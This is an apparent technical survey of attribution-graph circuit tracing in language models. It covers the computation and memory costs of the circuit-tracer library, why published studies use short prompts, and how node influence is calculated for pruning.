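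A program can also reuse rows from one graph in the next. In a model that attends only to earlier positions, adding a token at the end doesn't change the activations or attention weights before it, so the edges among the earlier nodes stay the same. The 201st token therefore needs passes only for its own hundred features and the new logits. Rows can also be reused across the tokens of a model's answer, which would otherwise take a separate graph for each token. The full graph for the last token already contains the feature rows of all the earlier graphs and lacks only their logit rows. However, if a program computes rows only for the nodes that matter most for one output, the next output may need different ones.

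### Ablation and patching

Ablation measures a feature's importance by setting the feature to zero, rerunning the model and recording how the output changes. Each feature needs its own forward pass, which Hanna and colleagues say takes a lot of computation even for small models. Ablation needs about as many passes as an attribution graph, 20,000 in the 200-token example, and the work grows with prompt length in the same way. But each forward pass gives only the feature's total effect on the output, summed over every path, while a backward pass gives thousands of separate edges.

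Testing edges one at a time takes far more computation. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits by repeating such tests between a model's components, using one forward pass per step. Testing every possible feature-to-feature edge with its own pass would take a million passes for a 20-token prompt and 95 million for a 200-token prompt.

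The computation is manageable when researchers test larger units. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) counts 50 forward passes to measure how 50 regions of an image affect a model's reasoning, even for a reasoning trace of 2,000 tokens.

Ablation has the advantage of testing the original model, in which attention patterns can change and MLPs respond as they normally would. But removing one component at a time can make an important component look unimportant, because others may compensate. Kamath and colleagues found signs that when one attention head stops attending to a token, a later head may start attending to it instead. They had to alter many heads to change the output, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads.

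Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching from gradients. Neel Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version of it, then runs one backward pass from the output. The estimated effect of swapping an activation $a$ from one run into the other is

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{current}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{output}}{\partial a}$$

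Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every activation at once. Because the number of passes is fixed, going from 20 tokens to 1,000 takes roughly 50 times as much computation, plus the extra computation for attention, instead of at least 2,500 times as much.

The estimates are less reliable than actual patching. Nanda finds them decent for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream vector. The gradient gives the slope at one point, and a large swap moves the activations far enough that the slope changes. He recommends the method for finding hypotheses to test more rigorously.

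Attribution graphs also use gradients, but in the frozen model the slope is the same for a change of any size, so their edge weights are exact for that model. Attribution patching approximates the effects of changes in the real model.

A single backward pass can also pick out the important nodes of a transcoder graph. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) isolates a subgraph with one forward pass and one backward pass. A backward pass from the output can score each node's effect on that output, but it does not separate the nodes' effects on one another. The same limit applies in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, where a single pass gives every hidden state a relevance score, but tracing how relevance moves from one layer to the next requires treating each hidden state as a new target.

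### Tracing attention from one forward pass

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that needs no backward pass through the model and no transcoders. Its nodes are whole attention heads, MLPs and token embeddings. Unlike those in ordinary attribution graphs, its edges show which earlier components caused a head to attend from one token to another.

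The method starts from the components that directly affect the chosen logit. Each time a head attends to a token, the method splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. It then projects each output onto directions taken from $W_{QK}$, the matrix the head uses to score pairs of tokens. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate cause. The method ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges, and the method repeats the procedure on the heads they lead back to.

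The model runs only once, but the search also requires computation. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads and an MLP in each layer, and each head has 64 directions. A head in the last of the model's 12 layers therefore has 144 earlier components and 9,216 candidates on the query side alone. After each removal, the program recomputes that head's attention weights over all available positions, so this step also takes longer as the prompt grows. However, the program does this for one head at a time, and only for the heads it reaches.

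The resulting graphs are small. Franco and colleagues tested the method on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For Gemma-2-2B, the average graph had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges under an earlier version of the method.

ACC++ gives up the detail that features provide. A node that stands for a whole MLP shows that the MLP mattered, but not which of its many functions the model used. The edges are easier to interpret than the nodes. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each edge from text that activates it strongly, then checked whether a judge model accepted the description more often for such text than for random text. By this test, 63% of the edges in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model tested.

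## Running time and memory in circuit-tracing software

Tracing a long prompt can exhaust a GPU's memory before it becomes too slow to be practical, so much of the design of circuit-tracer, the open-source library by Hanna and colleagues, aims to save memory. Some of the memory use depends only on the model and its transcoders, and the rest grows linearly or quadratically with prompt length.

### Memory for the model and transcoders

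At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with two billion parameters, such as Gemma-2-2B, takes 4 GB of memory, and one with 14 billion takes 28 GB.

The transcoders can be far larger than the model. Hanna and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features for Gemma-2-2B. If the residual stream were 2,000 numbers wide, slightly narrower than it really is, the encoder vectors would take 10 GB. A feature in the first of the 26 layers has 26 decoder vectors, and one in the last layer has a single decoder vector. If the features are spread evenly over the layers, they have 13.5 decoder vectors each on average, which would take 135 GB in total, over thirty times as much as the model. A per-layer transcoder with the same number of features would need only 10 GB for its decoder vectors.

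The library therefore leaves the decoder vectors on disk by default and loads only those of active features onto the GPU, as needed. With 100 active features per token position, a 200-token prompt uses at most 20,000 of the 2.5 million features, or less than 1%. Hanna and colleagues report that, as a result, the model and its transcoders together take up about as much memory as the model alone.

Encoder vectors are harder to leave out, because the program has to apply every one of them to find which features are active. But it can work through them one layer at a time, which takes about 0.4 GB per layer in this example. Another developer's package of version 0.5.0, built from a copy of the library's code, has an option to load encoders as well as decoders on demand.

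### Memory that grows with the prompt

The table shows how much memory the prompt adds for the 18-layer example with 100 active features per token position. These figures are calculated, not measured. The calculation uses a residual stream 2,000 numbers wide, 8 attention heads per layer and a batch of 256 copies of the prompt, the library's default. Each entry in the adjacency matrix takes 4 bytes, and every other number takes 2 bytes.

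| What the program holds | 20 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per layer and position in each copy | 0.4 GB | 3.7 GB | 18 GB | $n$ |
| Attention weights in each copy | 0.03 GB | 2.9 GB | 74 GB | $n^2$ |
| Decoder vectors of active features, cross-layer | 0.07 GB | 0.7 GB | 3.6 GB | $n$ |
| Adjacency matrix, feature nodes only | 0.016 GB | 1.6 GB | 40 GB | $n^2$ |

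The first two rows depend on the batch size. The first row is probably too low for real programs, which tend to keep more than one vector at each layer and position. Each head has one recorded attention weight for every pair of positions. These weights are the same in every copy, so a program could store them once, which would take 0.3 GB at 1,000 tokens. A program that runs 256 copies through ordinary software may store them 256 times.

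A smaller batch leaves room in memory for a longer prompt. If a GPU has 11 GB free after loading the model, and the adjacency matrix is stored elsewhere, the table's estimates give a maximum prompt length of about 265 tokens with a batch of 256 and about 670 tokens with a batch of 48. But the smaller batch needs more calls to the backward function. The full graph of a 200-token prompt takes 417 calls with a batch of 48, compared with 79 with a batch of 256.

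The memory needed for decoder vectors depends on the type of transcoder. The example's transcoder covers 17 of the model's 18 layers, so a cross-layer feature has nine decoder vectors on average. A per-layer transcoder has one decoder vector per feature, so it would need a ninth as much memory for this row, or 0.4 GB at 1,000 tokens. The figures are upper limits, because a feature active at several positions could use one stored set of vectors for all of them.

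### The adjacency matrix

The adjacency matrix holds the results of all the backward passes, so its size doesn't depend on the batch size. At 4 bytes per entry, a square matrix takes 16 MB for the 20-token prompt's 2,000 feature nodes, 1.6 GB for the 200-token prompt's 20,000 and 40 GB for the 1,000-token prompt's 100,000. Adding the error nodes, embeddings and ten logits raises the last figure to 56 GB.

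A program can save about 15% of the memory needed for the full square matrix by omitting the rows for error nodes and embeddings, which contain only zeros. It can save much more by computing rows for only a limited number of features. Hanna and colleagues do not specify in their paper whether circuit-tracer allocates memory for the full matrix or only for the rows it fills, so the table gives both sizes.

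| Tokens | Nodes of all kinds | Full square | Rows for all features and logits | Rows for at most 7,500 features and the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,370 | 22 MB | 19 MB | 19 MB |
| 200 | 23,610 | 2.2 GB | 1.9 GB | 0.7 GB |
| 1,000 | 118,010 | 56 GB | 47 GB | 3.5 GB |

The last column uses the library's current limit on feature nodes. Once a prompt has more active features than this limit, the matrix gains columns but no more rows, so its size grows in proportion to the prompt length instead of the square of the length.

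A program could also store only the entries that can be nonzero, about a fifth of the matrix. This would cut the matrix for the 1,000-token prompt from 56 GB to 11 GB, provided the entries were kept in a fixed order so that the program could work out each one's row and column from its position. Using 2 bytes per entry would halve the size again, with some loss of precision, but neither step would change how the matrix's size scales with prompt length.

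The memory needed for a full matrix grows with the square of the prompt length, so doubling the memory extends the longest possible prompt by only about 41%. In the example, a full matrix fills 40 GB at about 850 tokens and 80 GB at about 1,200.

The matrix takes up as much space in the computer's ordinary memory as it does on the GPU, so moving it there only changes which memory runs out. Google Colab, which lends out GPUs through the browser, provides 12.7 GB of ordinary memory and 15 GB of GPU memory on its free machines, according to Hanna and colleagues. For Gemma-2-2B with 6 to 13 active features at each layer and position, a full square matrix would fill the 12.7 GB at between 150 and 310 tokens, even if nothing else used that memory.

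### Hardware and default settings

Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The largest model they support in their 2025 paper has 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. Its weights would take 28 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, leaving 12 GB free on a 40 GB GPU, or 56 GB at 4 bytes per parameter.

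The memory recommendations do not include a prompt length. A GPU with 15 GB can trace Gemma-2-2B, but it may not be able to do so at every prompt length. More memory also makes attribution faster, because the program can use larger batches and move less data between the GPU and slower storage.

Users can control this trade-off between running time and memory with two settings, the batch size and an offload option that moves data to the computer's ordinary memory or to disk. Offloading frees GPU memory but requires extra transfers. It helps most when the model's weights leave too little room for the prompt, and it does not reduce the number of edges.

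According to an earlier version of the documentation by Hanna and colleagues, the program traced every active feature unless the user set a limit, but version 0.5.0 has a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. With default settings, the two versions can therefore produce graphs of very different sizes from the same long prompt, and the newer version may succeed on a prompt that exhausts memory in the older one.

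Even fairly short prompts reach this limit. A prompt with 100 active features per token position has 7,500 active features at 75 tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, a prompt would reach 7,500 at about 48 tokens if 6 features were active at each layer and position, and at about 22 tokens if 13 were active. A user who traces a paragraph with the default settings therefore gets incoming edges for only some of the active features.

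The library can also run the model through either TransformerLens, the default, or NNSight. TransformerLens supports common model families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. NNSight supports most models on Hugging Face, but Hanna and colleagues describe it as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. As of their 2025 paper, it also could not offload the model during attribution.

This matters most for the largest models. Version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for the Gemma 3 family, whose models range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These transcoders work only with NNSight. At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest model's weights take 54 GB, so the GPU that Hanna and colleagues recommended for larger models could not hold them all. In 2025 the library also needed the whole model on a single GPU, so a user could not simply split it between two smaller ones.

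### Run times

Hanna and Ameisen report that building a graph took from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model has about 23 times as many parameters, so the increase is roughly what one would expect if the number of backward passes stayed similar.

These times come from favourable conditions. Hanna and Ameisen traced at most 7,500 feature nodes per graph, partly because larger graphs "fit poorly in memory". Many of their prompts were also short. A typical one is: "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". They do not break the times down by prompt length, so their figures do not show how much longer a 200- or 1,000-token prompt would take.

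The hosted service on Neuronpedia was similarly fast. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, wrote that users would get a graph of Gemma-2-2B "a few seconds" after submitting a prompt. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025. Lin does not give prompt lengths either.

The table gives rough estimates of the times for longer prompts on Gemma-2-2B, with 156 active features per token position. They assume that an H100 GPU performs about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, the speed implied by Ameisen and colleagues' estimate of 210 hours for training a cross-layer transcoder. The upper end of each range assumes that a backward pass takes as much computation as one in training. The lower end assumes a twelfth of that, which is roughly what attribution needs on a short prompt.

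| Tokens | All features traced | At most 7,500 features traced |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 to 100 seconds | 2 to 24 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3.5 to 41 minutes | 10 seconds to 2 minutes |

The ranges leave out the pairwise attention work, which adds to the times at 1,000 tokens. They also apply only if the GPU is always busy. A program that waits for decoder vectors from disk, or uses small batches to save memory, could take considerably longer. Free Colab machines have much slower GPUs than an H100.

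Even so, the estimates suggest that memory is a bigger obstacle than time for a model of this size. An hour of computation for a full 1,000-token graph would be inconvenient but possible. The graph would have 156,000 feature nodes, plus error nodes and embeddings, so its full adjacency matrix would take over 130 GB, more than most single GPUs can hold. The limit of 7,500 features reduces both problems because the number of backward passes stays constant as the prompt grows, and only the length of each pass increases.

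### Limits of the hosted service

*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) introduced graphs for Qwen3-4B on Neuronpedia in August 2025, with a maximum of 64 tokens per prompt. Lin expected to raise the limit soon, after adding and benchmarking memory optimisations, particularly those in version 0.2.0 of circuit-tracer. That version added support for cross-layer transcoders and unspecified "memory improvements". The 64-token maximum was therefore specific to Neuronpedia at the time rather than inherent in the method.

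The size of the Qwen transcoders may have contributed to the limit. They have 163,840 features per layer, about ten times as many as the Gemma transcoders Neuronpedia used before. With a residual stream 2,000 numbers wide, the encoder for one layer takes about 0.66 GB, compared with 0.07 GB at the Gemma feature count. If the server keeps the encoders for all layers on the GPU, the Qwen transcoders leave much less memory for the prompt.

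An example in the documentation for Neuronpedia's graph server uses a batch size of 48 and at most 5,000 feature nodes, both lower than the library's defaults. For the prompt "1 2 " on Gemma-2-2B, the resulting file is about 2 MB even after pruning. Other files exceed 100 MB, so the hosted service uploads each graph straight to cloud storage, and the user's browser downloads it from there.

Large graphs are also hard to read on a screen. For prompts longer than 16 tokens, Lin added a button that spreads the graph out and lets the user scroll sideways, and demonstrated it on a 60-token prompt. Lin expected prompts for reasoning models to produce graphs with hundreds or thousands of tokens and nodes, and described the button as the first step towards displaying them.

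## Prompt lengths in published studies and the reasons for them

Most attribution graphs in published studies cover prompts of 5 to 30 tokens. A good GPU could handle prompts several times longer, so software limits only partly explain why the prompts are this short.

The table below covers work from 2025 and 2026. Two of the studies take slightly different approaches. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces its graphs back from a linear probe instead of a logit. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, in a model's activations. The graph therefore shows how the model came to represent the concept, even if the concept has no effect on the next word. The interpretability company Goodfire traced how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Lindsey and colleagues summarise that study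 alongside their own examples.

The lengths are counts of the words, numbers and punctuation marks in printed prompts. A model's own tokeniser would give slightly different figures.

| Study | Model | Transcoder | Prompt length in tokens | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, evaluation set | 18-layer research model | Cross-layer and per-layer | 8 to 30 | 260 prompts, traced with each transcoder |
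| Ameisen and colleagues, basic prompts | 18-layer research model | Cross-layer and per-layer | 4 to about 20 | 16 prompts listed |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cross-layer | About 6 to several tens | Ten case studies |
| Lindsey and colleagues, examples | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B | Per-layer or cross-layer | 6 to 8 | A few examples |
| Goodfire | GPT-2 | Cross-layer | 9 | One prompt |
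| *Tracing Multilingual Representations* | 4-layer and 12-layer models, Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer | 4 to 11 | A few types of sentence, in several languages |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Per-layer | 6 to 15 | One per dataset example, for each of five models |
| Palit and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer | About 10 plus a quotation, in one printed example | Many prompts, for four concepts at every layer |
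| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Per-layer | About 260, of which 256 are image tokens | About six |

Ameisen and colleagues drew their evaluation set from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Some of the printed samples begin mid-sentence, such as "arrangement, the optical fiber 104 is optically", which the model should complete with "coupled". The researchers evidently cut these samples from longer documents, so they chose the short lengths.

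The same sentence can also take up more token positions in one language than in another. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* reports that even a tokeniser trained on equal amounts of five languages often splits Arabic words into small fragments. Each fragment adds its own features to the graph, and the model's first few layers mostly recombine the fragments into words.

Only Yang and colleagues use inputs that are clearly longer than a hundred tokens. Some studies of retrieved documents and conversations also use long inputs, but they merge tokens into larger units.

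### A picture that takes up 256 positions

Gemma 3 4B can answer questions about pictures. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides a picture into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 image tokens, which enter the language model with the text. A picture of Mars followed by the four words "This is the planet" therefore takes up about 260 positions.

Yang and colleagues' transcoders keep 48 features active at each position in each of 34 layers, which gives about 424,000 feature nodes for this input. Image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, whereas text tokens attend only to earlier positions, so edges can join nearly twice as many pairs of positions. By the formula for possible edges, the graph could have about 86 billion edges between features, compared with 44 billion for a text of the same length.

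The researchers handled this mainly by computing incoming edges for at most 7,500 feature nodes, less than 2% of those active. They also ran the attribution at two bytes per number to save memory. At that precision, an adjacency matrix with rows only for those features and the logits would take about 6.5 GB, compared with about 376 GB for a full square matrix. After pruning, a graph usually had fewer than 2,000 features.

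A graph for a simple question about a picture, an input of 260 positions, took 20 minutes for Gemma 3 4B on one H100 GPU. With the same limit on feature nodes, Hanna and Ameisen needed only a minute or two for a model with 14 billion parameters. The picture input is about 17 times as long as one of their longer printed prompts, but Gemma 3 4B has less than a third as many parameters. If time grew in proportion to both, the picture would take about five times as long, but it took at least ten times as long. Differences in software, hardware or batch size may account for the rest.

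Preparing the features for people to read took much more computation than building the graph. To see what a feature responds to, researchers collect inputs that activate it strongly. For a graph with about 1,000 features, Yang and colleagues spent 20 GPU hours on this step, 60 times as long as on the attribution. A word and its context often suggest what a feature means in text, but the researchers say that all 256 tokens of an image may reveal no more than a single text token. For pictures, they relied on maps of where the vision encoder attended, which sometimes missed the relevant part. For a graph of a sea otter, adding 30 more pictures of sea otters made the features noticeably easier to interpret.

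In the graph for the Mars example, features for planets in general fed into a feature for Mars. Features for space shuttles were also active, even though the picture contained no spacecraft. When the researchers suppressed the Mars features and activated features for Earth, the output became related to Earth. They ran this test on a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the result is weaker evidence about Gemma itself than a test on the original model would be.

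In another example, the model gave five as the number of fingers on a hand that had six. The graph contained no feature for six, but it had a path from visual features of a hand to the number five.

All these tasks involve naming, counting or adding something in a picture, with only a few words of text. They show that the software can handle 260 positions, but a graph of a 260-token document may be harder to read, because the document's meaning depends on the relationships between many separate words.

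### The expense of computing many graphs

Ameisen and colleagues give the clearest statement that computation limited a study. They used only 260 prompts to evaluate their graphs "due to the expense of graph generation". This explains the number of prompts rather than their length, but the two are connected because the same amount of computation can produce many graphs for short prompts or a few for long ones.

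A full graph of a 200-token prompt takes about 104 times as much computation as one of a 20-token prompt, according to the earlier estimates for the 18-layer model. The computation for 260 graphs at 20 tokens would therefore be enough for only two or three at 200 tokens. A single graph at 1,000 tokens would take twelve times as much computation as the whole evaluation set.

The evaluation also compared cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and neurons, as well as dictionaries of different sizes. Each comparison required a new set of graphs for the same prompts, so longer prompts would have left too few examples for a reliable average.

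Checking the graphs can take even more computation. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence in a graph predicts real effects by ablating every active feature on 20 prompts and measuring how the model's output changed. Influence predicted the effect of an ablation better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. With 20 tokens per prompt and a hundred features per token, the test would take 40,000 runs of the model, and they repeated it with several ranges of layers. It would be hard to repeat on long prompts because every added token brings more features to ablate and makes every run longer.

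Computation is a less convincing explanation for the short prompts in case studies, because a researcher may need only one or two graphs. Some users are limited by their software or a hosted service, but a laboratory with its own GPUs could trace a paragraph. Short graphs are also easy enough to generate that Neuronpedia's users had made more than 7,000 by August 2025, according to Lindsey and colleagues.

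### The time it takes to read a graph

Reading a graph takes much longer than generating it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) says that understanding a circuit takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. A Neuronpedia podcast gave an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced circuit tracer. Both are informal estimates by people who do this work, not timed measurements.

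The size of the graphs makes these estimates plausible. Ameisen and colleagues say that even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. An analyst has to label and group the important features, then follow the edges between the groups. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no single method could produce all the groups they needed. They sometimes started from machine-written labels for individual features, but generally found human-written ones more reliable.

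A short prompt gives a rough estimate of how long the graph for a longer one would take to read. With the default settings, the graph for one seven-token acronym prompt had 55 nodes after pruning. If reading such a graph takes two hours, each node takes about two minutes. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten, so the graph for a 200-token prompt might go from 20,000 feature nodes to 2,000, which would take about 70 hours to read at the same rate. The real figure could be much lower, because the same feature often recurs at several positions and needs only one label, and an analyst might skip large parts of the graph. It could also be higher, because a graph with more nodes has more possible paths to follow.

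Feature labels can also be wrong, even for very short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled one addition feature as a detector of sums ending in 5, but it detected the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They found the mistake by plotting the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. No comparable list exists of the text that could appear in a long document.

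Yang and colleagues describe the same obstacle in their study of pictures. They had human experts label and group the features because they considered this more accurate than automated methods. They say the effort this took made their circuits hard to evaluate quantitatively.

Reading time matters less when researchers already know what to look for. Hanna and Ameisen studied whether a model chooses between "a" and "an" by planning the noun that follows. They computed a graph for every example in their datasets, analysed some by eye, and then wrote a program to find the planning features in the rest. A feature qualified if it was active at the last position and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. The program gave results similar to those of the manual search.

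Palit and colleagues needed even less reading for part of their study because they reduced each graph to 35 statistics, such as how concentrated influence was in a few nodes. They used these statistics to predict how accurate a probe would be at a given layer. The predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Researchers can calculate such statistics for a graph of any size, but the statistics do not show what individual features do.

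Reading time is therefore a strong reason to keep prompts short when researchers explore a graph without a fixed hypothesis. It is a weaker reason when researchers search graphs automatically, although the prompts printed in Hanna and Ameisen are just as short.

### Answers that depend on attention

Some graphs are of little use even when someone has time to read them, because they leave out the important step, which is how the model selects where to attend. The "Aunt Sally" example involves induction, in which a model repeats a pattern from earlier in the text. Attention heads that perform induction find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to whatever came after it, but the graph for this prompt doesn't show that search. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain this step, so their graphs might be worse than those methods in this respect.

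A researcher can guess what is missing from the graph for induction, but this is harder for a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model chose B. In the graph, this choice comes from a feature that responds to text after "(b)" and a direct path from the letter B in the question. The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right.

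On further investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The researchers think attention uses this kind of information to select an option, but they are unsure how. For example, the model might link the letter B to 1945 with a shared internal marker and then attend directly to the letter.

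The problem arises when the model has to find the right piece of information among several in its input. Length alone doesn't cause it, since the induction prompt has only about 14 tokens and the multiple-choice prompt about 28. But longer prompts usually contain more names, facts and instructions, so attention probably determines the answer more often. Confirming this would require counting such failures at different prompt lengths.

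There is better evidence that the problem influenced which tasks researchers chose. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on case studies in which attention patterns were not central to the computation. This would tend to rule out tasks such as answering questions about a passage, where the main task is often finding the relevant sentence. The later method of Kamath and colleagues can explain some attention patterns, but it produces extra terms that increase both the computation required and the time needed to read the graph.

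### Tasks that need only a few words

Many of the behaviours that researchers wanted to study fit into a single short sentence. For the eight-token prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths to "basketball". One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other runs from Jordan's name to features related to basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other path, which suggests that the two work largely in parallel. Adding a paragraph about Jordan's career would have made the graph larger and might have changed the behaviour being studied, because the model could have copied the answer from the text instead of recalling it.

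Arithmetic needs even fewer tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit changed as if the model had added 9 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits, because suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 expected from this pattern.

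Short prompts also make graphs easier to compare, because changing one word in a short sentence changes few other features, and differences between the two graphs are easier to attribute to that word. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* compares graphs for equivalent sentences about the four seasons in French, English and German. Each prompt in Hanna and Ameisen's study leads towards a particular word, such as "accountant", that determines the form of the word before it. The choice between "a" and "an" is then a clear test of whether the model has planned the noun.

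The ability of the models studied also limits prompt length, since there would be little point in tracing a long chain of reasoning in a model that could not complete it. Most researchers outside the large companies work with small open models, and Lindsey and colleagues say that the behaviours found in these are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Of the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen traced, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was needed. The 18-layer research model was much better at addition when the prompt began with "calc:".

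Rhyming couplets show this limit for a task that spans more words. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku activates features for "rabbit" before it starts the second line, then writes the line to end with that word. Anthropic reports that when researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but even they rarely planned far ahead.

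Other tasks cannot be shortened in this way. A model that works through a hard problem in writing may produce thousands of words, and each step can depend on any earlier step. Anthropic says that researchers will have to improve both the method and how they interpret its results to trace this kind of reasoning, perhaps with help from AI.

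## Computing and keeping only the most influential nodes

A program can shrink an attribution graph at two stages, in both cases by ranking nodes by influence, an estimate of how much each node contributes to the output. Before computing the edges into a feature, it can skip that feature if its influence is low, which saves one backward pass and one row of the adjacency matrix. After computing the edges, it can delete the nodes and edges that matter least, which is called pruning. Pruning makes a graph easier to read but doesn't reduce the computation needed to produce it.

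### How to calculate influence

An edge weight covers only the direct effect of one node on another. A feature with a weak direct edge to the logit can still matter a great deal if it activates other features that raise the logit. Ameisen and colleagues therefore count every path from a node to the output:

1. Take the absolute value of each edge weight, so that an edge that lowers its target counts as much as one that raises it.
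2. Divide each weight by the total of all the weights into the same target. Each target's incoming edges then sum to 1.
3. Multiply these shares along each path to the logit and add up the results for all paths.

In matrix form, with $A_{s\to t}$ as the edge weight from source $s$ to target $t$:

$$M_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{u} |A_{u\to t}|}, \qquad B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

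- $M$ has a row for each target and a column for each source. $M_{t,s}$ is the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$.
- $B$ has the same layout. $B_{t,s}$ is the combined strength of all paths from $s$ to $t$.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

$M^2$ covers paths of two edges, $M^3$ paths of three, and so on. The series ends because every edge leads to a later layer, which limits how long a path can be. A node's influence is its entry in the logit's row of $B$. If the graph has several logits, its influence is the average of its entries in those logits' rows, weighted by each logit's probability.

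The pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues multiplies $B$ by the list of logit probabilities without first transposing $B$ (swapping its rows and columns). When the rows of $B$ are targets, this product uses the logits' columns, which contain only zeros because no edge leaves a logit. Code that uses this layout therefore has to add the transpose.

Here is an example with five nodes: an embedding E, an error node R, two features F1 and F2, and a logit L.

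| Target | Incoming edge weights | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 4 from E, −1 from R | 0.8 from E, 0.2 from R |
| F2 | 2 from E, 2 from F1 | 0.5 from E, 0.5 from F1 |
| L | −2 from F1, 3 from F2 | 0.4 from F1, 0.6 from F2 |

F2 reaches the logit by one path, so its influence is 0.6. F1 has a direct edge of weight 0.4 and a path through F2 that adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, for a total of 0.7. F1 is therefore more influential than F2, although its direct edge to the logit is weaker. E contributes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 through F1 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through its direct edge to F2, for a total of 0.86. R contributes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 through F1.

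A node's influence is also the probability that a random walk back from the logit visits it. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's sources, chosen at random with the shares as probabilities. It ends when it reaches an embedding or an error node. E and R together have an influence of 1 because every walk ends at one of them. The influences of all the nodes add up to 2.3, which is the average number of steps in a walk.

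Inverting the whole matrix gives the influence of every node on every other, but most of these values aren't needed to rank the nodes. With 156 active features per token position, the graph for a 1,000-token prompt on Gemma-2-2B has about 183,000 nodes. Inverting a general matrix of that size takes roughly $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations. By the earlier estimates, the backward passes for 7,500 features take between $5 \times 10^{15}$ and $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, so ranking by full inversion could take as much computation as the backward passes.

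Solving only for the logits is far quicker. If $p$ lists the logit probabilities, with zeros for all other nodes, the influences are

$$r = M^{\top}p + (M^{\top})^2 p + (M^{\top})^3 p + \cdots$$

Each term is the previous one multiplied by $M^{\top}$, so the program only multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so 27 multiplications cover the longest possible path. Even with the full matrix, they take about $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ operations, about 7,000 times fewer than inversion.

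### Choosing features before computing their edges

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues suggest an adaptive algorithm that computes only the most influential part of the graph:

1. Run a backward pass from each logit to get its incoming edges.
2. Estimate every node's influence from the edges computed so far.
3. Run backward passes from the features with the highest estimates among those not yet explored.
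4. Update the estimates and repeat, until the number of explored nodes reaches a set limit.

An unexplored feature stays in the graph as a source, with edges to every explored target it affects. But it has no incoming edges, so the algorithm treats it as an error node, and the graph doesn't show what activated it.

Early estimates can be too low, so the algorithm may explore a less influential feature first. In the five-node example, the logit's edges give F2 an estimate of 0.6 and F1 an estimate of 0.4. A program limited to one feature would therefore explore F2. It would then find the path from F1 through F2, which raises F1's estimate to 0.7, but it would have already reached its limit and could not explore F1, the more influential feature.

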